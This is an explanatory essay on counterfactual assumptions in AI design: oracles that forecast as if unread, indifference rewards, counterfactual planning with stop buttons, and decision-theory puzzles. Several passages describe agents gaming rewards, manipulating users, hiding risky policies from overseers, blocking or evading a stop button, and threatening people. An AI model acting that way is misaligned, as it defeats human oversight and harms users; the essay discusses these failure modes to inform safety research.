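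In the causal reading, jurors set "RM was in the brawl" to false and cut it off from its causes, as in an intervention. They still have to explain why a journalist would mention a brawl that RM wasn't in, and why a judge would tell them to ignore it. They might suppose that a conspiracy put pressure on both. Since a guilty man wouldn't need to be framed, they conclude that RM is innocent, although the judge only wanted to stop the brawl from counting against him.

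Under the evidential reading, the jurors condition on RM's absence from the brawl in the ordinary way. They keep the links between the absence and its usual causes, so they also have to reconcile it with those causes. Suppose he has a tattoo of the Montague gang, and the jurors know that every member of that gang took part. If he wasn't there, he can't be a member, so the tattoo needs another explanation. Armstrong imagines a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep. If things that strange are going on, the jurors may start to doubt the rest of the case against RM too.

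Jurors who use the closest world suppose that the journalist and the judge never mentioned a brawl and that RM has no tattoo. They accept that this conflicts with what they have seen, but it is easy to imagine and requires no conspirators. They can then assess the remaining evidence as usual.

That works less well for a juror who is an old friend of RM, watched him plan the brawl for days and saw it happen. To remove the brawl, this juror would have to discard a large part of their experience. Armstrong suggests using the closest model instead, which means reasoning as a similar person would if they had no special knowledge of the subject. Most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist finds it much harder because a lifetime of studying fossils points to 66 million.

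### How a conspiracy becomes the likeliest explanation

Some invented numbers show how the conspiracy takes over. Consider a million trials of people who have never been in a brawl. In 100 of them, conspirators arrange an exchange like the one in RM's trial. In another 10, a journalist and a judge make the same honest mistake about the defendant's record. A juror who assumes that there was no brawl, but still counts the exchange as evidence, is left with those 110 trials:

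P(conspiracy | no brawl, exchange) = 100/110 ≈ 91%

Before the journalist spoke, the chance of a conspiracy was one in 10,000. It rises so much because the judge's instruction rules out the obvious explanation, which is that RM was in the brawl. Suppose the other evidence makes RM 60% likely to be guilty, and a conspiracy would lower that to 5%. The juror's estimate is then

0.91 × 5% + 0.09 × 60% ≈ 10%

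The judge presumably wanted the jurors to arrive at 60%. If honest mistakes happened in 1,000 of the million trials, the chance of a conspiracy would be only 9%, and the estimate of guilt would be 55%. A strange explanation can therefore dominate no matter how rare it is, as long as the other explanations are even rarer.

The conspiracy also depends on the order of the jurors' steps. Armstrong's jurors first intervene to remove the brawl, then try to explain everything they saw at the actual trial. In Pearl's full procedure, they would use the evidence first and then remove the brawl. This avoids the conspiracy because, without a brawl, the journalist would have had nothing to blurt out, so there would be no exchange to explain.

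The tattoo is harder to deal with. If members took part in the brawl because they were in the gang, cutting the arrow leaves RM in the gang. The jurors then believe that he is a member, that every member took part, and that he didn't. If the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, the arrow runs the other way, and without the brawl he would never have joined the gang. Armstrong objects that causal readings depend on details like this, which modellers can often fill in either way.

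### Four forecasts for an oracle that expects readers

Suppose the ministry's press office has invited reporters to a briefing at noon on Monday, where the minister will read out the oracle's forecast. The oracle's data includes the invitation. The oracle must still assume that nobody learns its answer, and its forecast depends on which of Armstrong's readings it uses (the figures are again illustrative).

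| Reading | What the oracle does with the invitation | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Keeps it and infers what stopped the briefing | 70% |
| Causal | Keeps it, so reporters arrive and hear nothing | 40% |
| Closest world | Imagines that the ministry asked in private | 20% |
| Closest model | Reasons as a bank expert who has never heard of the oracle | 20% |

The 70% comes from asking what could keep the forecast from everyone with a room full of reporters waiting for it. A phone call from the analyst's sister wouldn't be enough. Say that this happens in 10 of every 100,000 such weeks. In six of the 10, the ministry cancels the briefing because the bank is already running out of cash, and the bank then fails 90% of the time. In the other four the equipment breaks down, and rumours about the missing forecast raise the chance of failure to 40%. The forecast is

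0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

The bank's cash crisis plays the same role here as the conspiracy in the trial. It is unlikely on an ordinary Monday, but it becomes the best explanation once the oracle assumes that nobody learned anything from the briefing.

An oracle that intervenes doesn't have to infer what went wrong, so it assumes the bank's condition is unchanged. But the reporters are still in the room, and if their disappointment always starts the rumours, the oracle forecasts 40%.

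In the closest world there is no briefing, and the forecast is again 20%. It is hard to decide how much evidence to drop. The oracle can easily drop the invitation, but years of published forecasts are also evidence that people will read this one. If it drops those too, it is forecasting for a world with no usable oracles and a differently run banking system, where the forecast was 10%.

The closest model, Armstrong's less informed juror, has a similar problem because the juror judges a generic defendant instead of RM. An oracle that went equally far would give the forecast for a generic bank, perhaps 2%, which would be useless to a ministry worried about this one. The oracle has to lose its knowledge of its readers but keep its knowledge of the bank.

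A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed doing this by giving the question to a separate AI that receives only an approved list of observations. In the trial, the list would leave out the journalist's outburst. Human jurors can't do this, because once they have heard about the brawl, they may see signs of a gang member in everything RM does. The ministry could likewise give its oracle the bank's accounts and leave out the invitation. This is simple and probably removes most of the problem, but the oracle would still have what it learned in training. A system trained on years of financial news may know that the ministry publishes its forecasts.

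### When the assumption has a probability of zero

The evidence might even be so strong that the oracle gives the unread week no chance at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain why that would be dangerous. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which explains data and answers questions without pursuing goals, and they want every question to have exactly one correct probability. An oracle that conditions on its answer going unread has to calculate

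P(bank fails | unread) = P(bank fails and unread) / P(unread)

If the probability of the unread week is zero, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. Zero divided by zero has no definite value, so forecasts of 0%, 20% and 95% all satisfy the training objective equally well. Bengio and Cohen's team compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that a system with hidden aims could use this freedom to pick the answer that furthers those aims, which is the kind of choice designers introduced the unread world to remove.

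A tiny probability can cause trouble too, because no real system calculates perfectly. Suppose an oracle's estimate of the numerator can be off by up to one in a million. If the unread week has a probability of one in 100,000 and the true forecast is 20%, the oracle could answer anything from 10% to 30%. If the probability is one in a million, the same error allows any answer from 0% to 100%.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* nevertheless recommends questions of this kind, such as what would happen if the system's output were deleted immediately. The assumption may be false but must not contradict the system's data. As safeguards, the paper adds a second copy of the system to check whether releasing the answer might do harm, and a filter to reject questions whose assumption is impossible or too improbable.

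The filter could reject the ministry's question, which was meant to keep the oracle from influencing officials. The more reliably officials read their forecasts, the less probable an unread week becomes, until the filter rules it out. A device that hides one answer in 100 avoids this by giving the assumption a real probability of 1%. Intervention also avoids it, because it never divides by the probability of the unread week, but the oracle may have no examples to learn from, as with Holtman's blank screens.

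### Letting the purpose choose the world

Armstrong concludes that the reason for making an assumption can matter more than its content. Suppose someone asks you to assume, because a famous television commentator said so, that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. If the point is to imagine that the commentator is careful and accurate, you can ignore the fossils. If the question is about a conspiracy of palaeontologists to hide the true date, an expert should instead set aside what they know about their colleagues and look at it as an outsider would. In the trial, the purpose is to treat RM fairly, so jurors should not invent a conspiracy on his behalf.

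One commenter liked the essay but thought that this last step contained most of the difficulty. People use common sense to work out which world a judge has in mind, and Armstrong doesn't explain how a program could do the same. Another commenter was more optimistic, arguing that people construct counterfactuals, and that anyone who knows what they are for is 90% of the way to constructing them. This commenter suggested judging a way of reasoning about counterfactuals by how well agents that use it perform across many possible worlds. The commenter admitted that this is somewhat circular, since someone has to decide which worlds are possible, but thought that all reasoning has to start from some assumptions.

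The objection seems right about the trial. Jurors who know that the purpose is fairness still don't know whether they may consider the tattoo. It is evidence about RM's character that they saw for themselves, but it also reveals that he was in the brawl. Courts therefore need detailed rules of evidence for such cases.

The ministry asks the same kind of question every week, so it could write its own rules listing what the oracle should keep (the bank's accounts, the state of other banks) and what it should drop (the briefing, any mention of the forecast). Such rules would be much harder to write for an AI that takes instructions from anyone on any subject. That AI would have to infer what people mean and then reason from an assumption that contradicts its information.

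### Testing language models on false premises

The simplest tests of the second ability use logic problems. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models problems from six datasets. Some problems fitted what the models had learned and others contradicted it, for example by treating all cats as Siamese. The models averaged 72% on the first kind and 58% on the second, even though they were told to use only the premises. Asking a model beforehand whether the conclusion was believable reduced the gap to 7 points.

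Models trained to reason step by step have nearly closed that gap. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini scored up to 99.7% on valid Japanese arguments with unbelievable conclusions, while the older GPT-4o scored about 80%. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6% when logic conflicted with intuition, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 85.3% to 53.6%.

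A logic problem supplies all the premises, whereas a forecaster has to change one fact and keep using everything else it knows. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) used short causal questions to test whether language models can do this. In one, the model reads that excessive rain makes deserts expand and has to say whether excessive rain helps cacti grow. The expected answer is yes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking got 90% to 100% right when the stated fact agreed with what they knew, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when it contradicted it. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples barely helped.

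Some of those errors may be disagreements about which world to imagine. For example, a very rainy desert might not suit a cactus. Yamin and colleagues also ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy, and expect the answer "Italy", but someone could reasonably reply that the French would have built their tower in a French city.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions with several good answers, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. They scored the explanations on their causal steps and their coverage of the important points. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Among answers that scored below 60, between 14.5% (for GPT-5.5) and 38.8% drifted from the premise, depending on the model, and between 49% and 70% had gaps in the causal story.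 Another model, GPT-5.4, did the scoring. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges, but they are better for comparing models than for measuring how good any of them is. An oracle with these weaknesses might keep to the premise that nobody reads its forecast and still skip steps in working out what happens to the bank.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel to the judge's order to disregard something. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade a text from 0 to 5 and sometimes included a low score from a supposed earlier evaluation. The earlier score lowered the average grade by 0.43 points. When they added an instruction to disregard it, the average still fell by 0.46 points.

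The instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages into categories. A wrong label from an earlier evaluation reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the instruction it was 74% accurate whether or not the label was there. The grading result comes from one text, and both results come from one fairly old model, so they mainly show that designers can't assume such an instruction will work.

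Under the closest-model reading, a system must reason as someone who knows less than it does. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models can do this when they play characters. In one of the 480 scenes, two mechanics mention in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and the model plays a bystander who doesn't understand Spanish. Each scene is paired with another that has a different object and place, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

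Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, characters used the secret 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when they couldn't understand the speech, and 72 points more often when they couldn't hear it. Most of these models correctly stated what the character knew when asked directly. Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol, rarely gave the secret away.

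But good behaviour could depend on trivial details. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from never using the secret to using it 62 points more often than guessing would explain. Changing four features of the prompt together raised the figure for the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 21 points.

The most reliable remedy was to keep the secret out of the model's input, which cut the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero. This supports the commenter's idea of an approved list of observations. Removing the secret worked best when Zhang replaced it with what the character could still notice, such as someone putting an object away. In four models, deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the visible part only 32% of the time, compared with 100% when Zhang left that part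 in. Similarly, the ministry would want to remove the briefing from the oracle's data but keep whatever made officials worry about the bank.

Another approach is to train the model to believe the assumption. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents that treated thousands of false facts as true. Each fact also appeared in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe any new fact placed there. Before training, the model often acted on a false fact but nearly always said the fact came from the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the share of answers that acted on a new false fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% to 86%.

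A model that treats an assumption as something it has been told can look for a reason it was told, as Armstrong's jurors do. If the model believed the assumption instead, that difficulty might disappear, but the strange explanations could return. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the trained model made up an authority for the false fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. The belief also weakened when users challenged it or asked questions that took the truth for granted. Similarly, an oracle that believed it had no readers might give up that belief when it saw the press office's invitation, or it might invent some other reason for the briefing and base its forecast on that.

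## How the choice of world changes what an agent does

People who read a forecast made for a world where it goes unread can adjust for the difference between that world and their own. This is harder when the system also acts, because it chooses an action that suits the hypothetical world and carries it out in the real one.

Suppose the ministry replaces its oracle with an agent that writes a weekly report on the bank and can also lend the bank money. Depositors read the report, and the designers don't want the agent to choose its wording to influence them. A device already deletes one report in 100 at random, so the designers have the agent behave as if the device deleted every report.

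### Acting as if an event could not happen

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the term "effective disbelief" for an agent that acts as if an event won't happen, even though it doesn't believe this. They compare two agents that bet on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails, so it bets against heads at any odds. The other is not certain, but it gets the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Its bet can't change that reward, so it too bets against heads at any odds.

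In general, let Z be the event to disregard, R the agent's normal reward and c any constant. The new reward is

R′ = c if Z happens, and R if it does not

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent maximising R′ behaves exactly like one that maximises R and treats Z as impossible. Armstrong's wire through a noisy gas relies on the same formula. The agent must be unable to affect the chance of Z, as in the erasure design.

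For the ministry, Z is people reading the report. Suppose that a bank failure costs $100 million and a loan costs $20 million. If nobody reads the report, the bank fails 20% of the time without a loan and 5% of the time with one. If people read it, some of them panic, and the figures are 95% and 10%. The expected costs, in millions, are:

| Action | Report deleted | Report read |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 95 |
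| Lend | 25 | 30 |

The agent considers only the first column, so it waits. But people read 99 reports in 100, so waiting costs about $94 million on average and lending about $30 million. The agent has no false beliefs. If asked how likely people were to read the report, it could correctly answer 99%, but it has no reason to prepare for the run. It would also bet the whole emergency fund to win $1 if the report went unread, because it would lose only in weeks when people read the report, and it ignores those weeks.

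Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot at a concert whose job is to give wristbands to people who are 18 or over and later sell drinks. Half of the crowd is under 18, and two people in three look like they belong to their true age group. The robot earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. It loses a point each time it asks to see ID, and a point each time a human, who checks 1% of people at random, finds that it made a mistake. The best strategy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly by appearance.

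If the robot acts as though the human checks everyone, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. That removes the scheme to sell more drinks, but the robot still serves teenagers. Among 600 people with these proportions, 200 adults and 100 teenagers get wristbands. The robot plans as though the human will catch all 100 teenagers, so it treats any wristband left in place as proof of age. The human actually catches about one of them, and the robot serves the other 99.

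### Rewards from a world that never happens

Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods changes the robot's reward but not its beliefs about the evening. The robot earns a point for serving a customer who would have had a wristband if it had always asked for ID. Whether a customer meets that condition depends only on their age, so the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. The drawback, they point out, is that people can no longer use the real wristbands to control the robot. If a human took one away from a drunken adult, the robot would still earn a point for selling that person a drink.

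Ryan Carey and colleagues proposed a similar reward for systems that recommend posts on social media. A system that maximises clicks can get more clicks by changing users' opinions. Carey and colleagues instead have it maximise the clicks it would get if users still had their original opinions.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that correlations can bring the manipulation back. Their example is a game that matches new players with opponents. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon caused the loss, and buy it. To remove the system's incentive to exploit this, designers reward it for what the player would have bought if their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

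This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is no better. Players learn the same skills from either opponent, and a player with an unchanged opinion buys the cheaper one. But suppose the flashy weapon is a mace. Losing to a mace changes the player's opinion of maces and also teaches the player how to use one:

| Opinion of the weapons | Skill learned | What the player buys |
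|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Sword | Longsword |
| Favours the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Unchanged | Mace | Never observed |

The reward depends on the last row, for which there are no data. The system may have learned that opinions drive purchases, in which case it predicts the longsword and has no reason to manipulate anyone. Or it may have learned that skills drive purchases, in which case it predicts the mace and pushes maces on new players as before. Both models fit the data perfectly. If a few real players fall in the last row, they may be very unusual, such as an artist who ignores how well weapons work and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on that artist's behaviour.

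One of the researchers behind the incentive framework accepted much of this in a comment. Their method shows whether a system gains by controlling something, but the system can still influence that thing as a side effect. The researchers changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. The researcher agreed that there might be subtleties. Armstrong and Gorman suggest defining the hypothetical world by a random future event, since nothing in the present correlates with it. The ministry's deletion device meets that condition, but a user's opinions don't.

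In another comment on the essay, Koen Holtman shows that the reward can still do some good. Suppose a system suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves after declining one. The user has a 50% chance of accepting each cat post. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but reading it makes the user so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. If the system has to calculate as if opinions stay the same, the average for pandas falls to 0.66, so it shows cats. But if every available post changes opinions, this calculation can't prevent the change. Holtman also doubts that a real recommender could work out a user's original opinions, because it has to infer them from clicks on posts that may already have changed them.

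### Planning in one world and acting in another

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* applies the idea to agents that take many actions. Such an agent works out the best action in a deliberately inaccurate planning world and performs the same action in the real one. The simplest version plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, although it keeps running indefinitely. It never develops abilities that would be useful only after that many steps, which makes its plans easier to check. If its designers gave it a bad goal for the distant future, that goal does no immediate harm. Its short planning horizon would also give people an advantage in a conflict with it.

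Another version has a stop button that works in the real world but does nothing in the planning world. Even if the agent expects someone to press the button, it plans as if it will carry on as usual, and has no direct reason to protect the button. The real agent also stops after a set time, or when its expected success in the planning world gets too high, which could mean its abilities are growing too fast for people to supervise.

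Holtman warns that an agent can still have an indirect incentive to block its stop button. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips considers threatening people to get their help. The people in its planning world think like real people, so they would be more likely to give in if they couldn't reach the button. The agent might then block the button to make its threats more effective, even though the button does nothing in the world it plans for. With luck, the plan would raise the agent's expected success enough to trigger the automatic stop before it blocks the button.

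The agent also doesn't prepare for being stopped. Suppose the ministry's agent withdraws money from a reserve account on Monday and plans to lend it to the bank on Tuesday. If an official stops the agent on Monday night, the bank doesn't get the loan. Holtman's basic design does nothing after it stops, but he notes that a more advanced one could follow a prepared shutdown procedure, which could complete the loan.

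### Why people want to press the button

AI safety researchers have also debated a design in which the button works but the agent can't change whether people want to stop it, because designers set those wishes by intervention during training. If people want to stop the agent, it earns its reward by letting them, and if nobody does, it earns its reward by doing its ordinary task.

The debate concerns whether a change of mind should arrive without a cause, like the flipped bit on the analyst's screen, or for ordinary reasons, like the fire alarm. Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose the agent can follow one of three policies:

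| Policy | Earnings if nobody stops it | Chance that people stop it | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |
| Risky and open | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Risky and hidden | 9.5 | 10% | 8.55 |

If people's wishes have ordinary causes, the agent maximises the last column and hides what it is doing. If designers fix those wishes by hand, the agent considers only the first column. It then acts openly, so people can see the danger and stop it, but it also has no reason to avoid alarming them. The agent doesn't choose the cautious policy under either assumption.

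A critic of the design imagined an agent that alarms people, sees them reach for the button, and locks the door. It might reason that their wish to press the button has an ordinary cause and so doesn't count. The designer replied that the agent can't detect interventions directly. In training, people's wishes sometimes change just after it does something alarming, and it still has to let them press the button. The critic answered that a capable agent would notice that real people, unlike those in training, react to its behaviour, and it might then stop behaving as it was trained to. An agent that didn't know which kind of case it was in could also provoke people to see whether they reacted.

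The critic eventually agreed that an agent has no reason to deceive people about the button if it assumes it can't affect their wishes. But the assumption is false, and people could take advantage of it. For example, someone could offer the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable only if nobody shut it down. The agent would accept, because it assumes the unsafe act wouldn't make anyone more likely to press the button.

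### Bets on the laws and on the past

An agent with no built-in false assumptions still has to imagine actions that it won't take. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets for which the choice of hypothetical world decides which action looks best. In the versions that Gallow gives, the bettor is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. In one case she bets on whether there is ever a miracle, and is certain that there isn't. In the other she bets on whether the universe began in a particular state, and is certain that it did. The payoffs are the same both times:

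| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should surely take A and collect $10. But suppose she uses causal decision theory and agrees with Lewis that a different choice would have taken a small miracle. If she is going to take A, she expects $10 but thinks B would have come with a miracle and paid $11. If she is going to take B, she expects $1 and thinks A would have come with a miracle and paid nothing. B looks better either way, so the theory recommends it.

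Dorr's view, on which the past would have been different instead, gives the right answer about miracles. It goes wrong in the same way when the bet is about the past:

| What a different choice would have required | Bet on the laws | Bet on the past |
|---|---|---|
| A small miracle | Takes B and wins $1 | Takes A and wins $10 |
| A different past | Takes A and wins $10 | Takes B and wins $1 |

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives another version that shows more clearly where the reasoning fails. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you will keep your arm down. If P is true, raising your arm wins $10 and keeping it down wins $1. If P is false, raising it loses $1 and keeping it down loses $10. On Lewis's view, your choice makes no difference to P, so raising your arm looks $9 better whether or not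 P is true. But if determinism is true, P must be false if you raise your arm, so you lose $1, and true if you keep it down, so you win $1. Kment shows that a slightly reworded bet causes the same trouble for Dorr's view.

One defence of causal decision theory, which Gallow attributes to the philosopher James Joyce, is that these aren't genuine decisions. Dorr replies that they are so far from ordinary life that we shouldn't trust our judgements about them. That is fair for the ministry's agent, since nobody will ask it to bet on the first moments of the universe. But the same problem could arise if a computer program bets on its own code, which it can know far better than anyone knows the early universe.

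### Keeping the laws and the past, one at a time

Gallow wants the bettor to take A in both cases. He uses a causal model with variables for her choice, whether there is a miracle, and her winnings. Her choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so intervening to change her choice doesn't introduce one, and A wins. A second model, which replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial state of the universe, gives the same result for the past.

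Gallow has to explain why the choice has no influence on miracles if, as Lewis thinks, the closest worlds where she chooses differently all contain one. He answers that we also have to look at other ways she could have made the same choice. In a deterministic world, even a slightly different way of taking A would have required a miracle. The same choice can therefore occur with or without a miracle, so it doesn't determine whether there is one. He compares this with the birth of Jesus and the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, when Protestants threw Catholic officials out of a window. The defenestration would not have happened without the birth, but the birth didn't guarantee it, because small differences at the birth could have changed the next 16 centuries.

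Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible. If there is no miracle and the initial state is the actual one, the bettor can only make the choice she actually makes, so no single model can contain the choice, the miracle and the initial state. Gallow can therefore hold either the laws or the past fixed, but not both at once.

Schwarz lists eleven worries about Gallow's theory in his post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One concerns combined bets. Suppose someone offers you a deal that pays if there is no miracle, and then another that pays if the past is unchanged. Under Gallow's theory, you should accept both. But if someone offers you the two as a single package, the theory has no model for that choice and doesn't settle whether you should accept, although the package is worth exactly as much as the separate deals.

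Gallow replied in the comments that sensible bets don't always combine into a sensible bet. It can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if a coin doesn't land heads, and also for one that wins $1 if it doesn't land tails, but it would be foolish to buy a ticket that wins only if the coin lands neither heads nor tails. This doesn't fully answer Schwarz, because his package pays the sum of the two deals, while Gallow's last ticket pays only if both conditions hold.

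Schwarz also asks whether the world's whole causal structure would be impossible to represent if two correct models can't always be combined into a larger one. Gallow thinks researchers may find richer models that can represent it. But Schwarz points out that a model with all three variables would need a result for the case where the bettor chooses differently. That result would be a miracle, a changed past or an impossible combination, all of which Gallow set out to avoid.

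Another worry also came up with the ministry's blank screen. A dam bursts, and the water sweeps away several cars on a valley road. If no cars had been there then, nobody would have died, and nobody would have held an inquiry into vanishing cars. But a model that removes the cars by intervention leaves the earlier traffic in place, so it predicts the inquiry. Gallow replies that the variables we normally use presuppose some background facts. Schwarz says he doesn't really understand this reply.

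### A rule that depends on determinism

Kment proposes holding fixed every fact that the decision doesn't cause, including the laws and the past, and considering each option only in worlds where those facts allow it. Under determinism, you could raise your arm only if the laws and the past allowed it, in which case P would be false and you would lose $1. Keeping your arm down wins $1, so it is the better option under this rule.

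This combines causal decision theory with its usual rival, evidential decision theory, which conditions on the action and asks what outcome to expect on learning that you had taken it. Kment's rule uses the evidential theory to the extent that you think facts outside your influence settle your choice, and the causal theory to the extent that you think they don't. The value of an option A is

U(A) = w × (evidential value if settled) + (1 − w) × (causal value if not settled)

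where w is the probability that such facts settle your choice, given that they allow A.

The evidential and causal theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle set on a game show. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. Yesterday, a forecaster who is 99% reliable put $1 million in the box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. Under the evidential theory, taking only the box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, because taking only the box is good evidence that it contains the million. Under the causal theory, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because your choice can't change what is already in the box.

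Kment's answer depends on what you believe about determinism. You should take one box if you are certain that the past and the laws settle your choice, and both if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, you weigh a $979,000 advantage for one box under the evidential theory against a $1,000 advantage for both boxes under the causal theory. If w is the same for both options and the forecaster is equally reliable either way, a w of just over 0.1% makes one box the better choice. In practice, then, the rule is less of a compromise than it looks, because someone who takes determinism even slightly seriously would follow the evidential theory here.

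It can also recommend saying something that is probably false. In one of Kment's examples, you have to say whether a deterministic law L is true, and all you care about is being right. There are three possibilities:

| Chance | Is L true? | What the laws and the past allow you to say |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | Only that L is false |
| 10% | Yes | Only that L is true |
| 30% | No | Either |

L is 70% likely to be true. But to evaluate saying that L is true, the rule discards the first row, where you couldn't say it. L is then true in 10 cases out of 40, or 25%. To evaluate saying that L is false, the rule discards the second row, and L is then false in 30 cases out of 90, or about 33%. Under this rule, you should therefore deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because it would be a mistake to count truths in an option's favor when they rule that option out. Many people will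 probably find this result hard to accept, even if the rule gets Ahmed's bets right.

### A program that knows its own code

An ordinary computer program is close to Kment's deterministic case, because its code and inputs determine its output. If the program can also work out its output in advance, it gives every other action a probability of zero. Evaluating those actions under the evidential theory then requires dividing zero by zero, as it did when the oracle was certain that people would read its answer.

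Using logic in place of probability leads to a different failure. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and searches for proofs about what it would get from each. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the program finds a proof that taking $10 would get it nothing, it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true only because the program responded to the proof by not taking the $10, which made the "if" part false.

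This suggests estimating the results of actions without deriving them from what the program can prove about itself. But one argument in decision theory holds that such counterfactual estimates should still match conditional ones, because anyone whose estimates differ can lose money for certain. Say a program thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a prize, given that it takes a certain action, but its counterfactual estimate is only 50%. A trader sells it a ticket for 89 cents that pays $1 if it takes the action and wins, with a refund if it doesn't take the action. When the program is about to choose, the trader offers to buy the ticket back for 51 cents as part of taking the action. The program now values the ticket at 50 cents, so it sells. It loses 38 cents if it takes the action, whether or not it would have won the prize, and breaks even if it doesn't.

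A defender of causal decision theory can reply that a program should refuse the first offer if it foresees the second. But a mismatch can also persist because experience never corrects it. A program that always takes one box in Newcomb's problem can go on believing that taking both would have paid more, because it never tries.

The evidential theory fails in a puzzle about a bridge, so the argument doesn't simply favour it. Crossing the bridge is worth $10, but a troll will blow it up, at a cost of $10, if the program crosses only because its logic is inconsistent. Suppose the program could prove that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It would then cross only if its logic was inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there were such a proof, its conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, the program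 can then prove that conclusion without assuming that a proof exists. It therefore doesn't cross, although it could have crossed safely.

The proposed solution is for the two estimates to agree in real situations but not in every hypothetical one. The program values crossing at $10 under both estimates. When it supposes that it has a proof that crossing leads to disaster, the conditional estimate falls, but the counterfactual one can stay at $10. The program could then have a good reason to cross even in the hypothetical situation, so crossing would no longer be a sign of faulty logic and the argument for disaster would fail. The proposal doesn't yet include a working method for learning estimates that behave this way.
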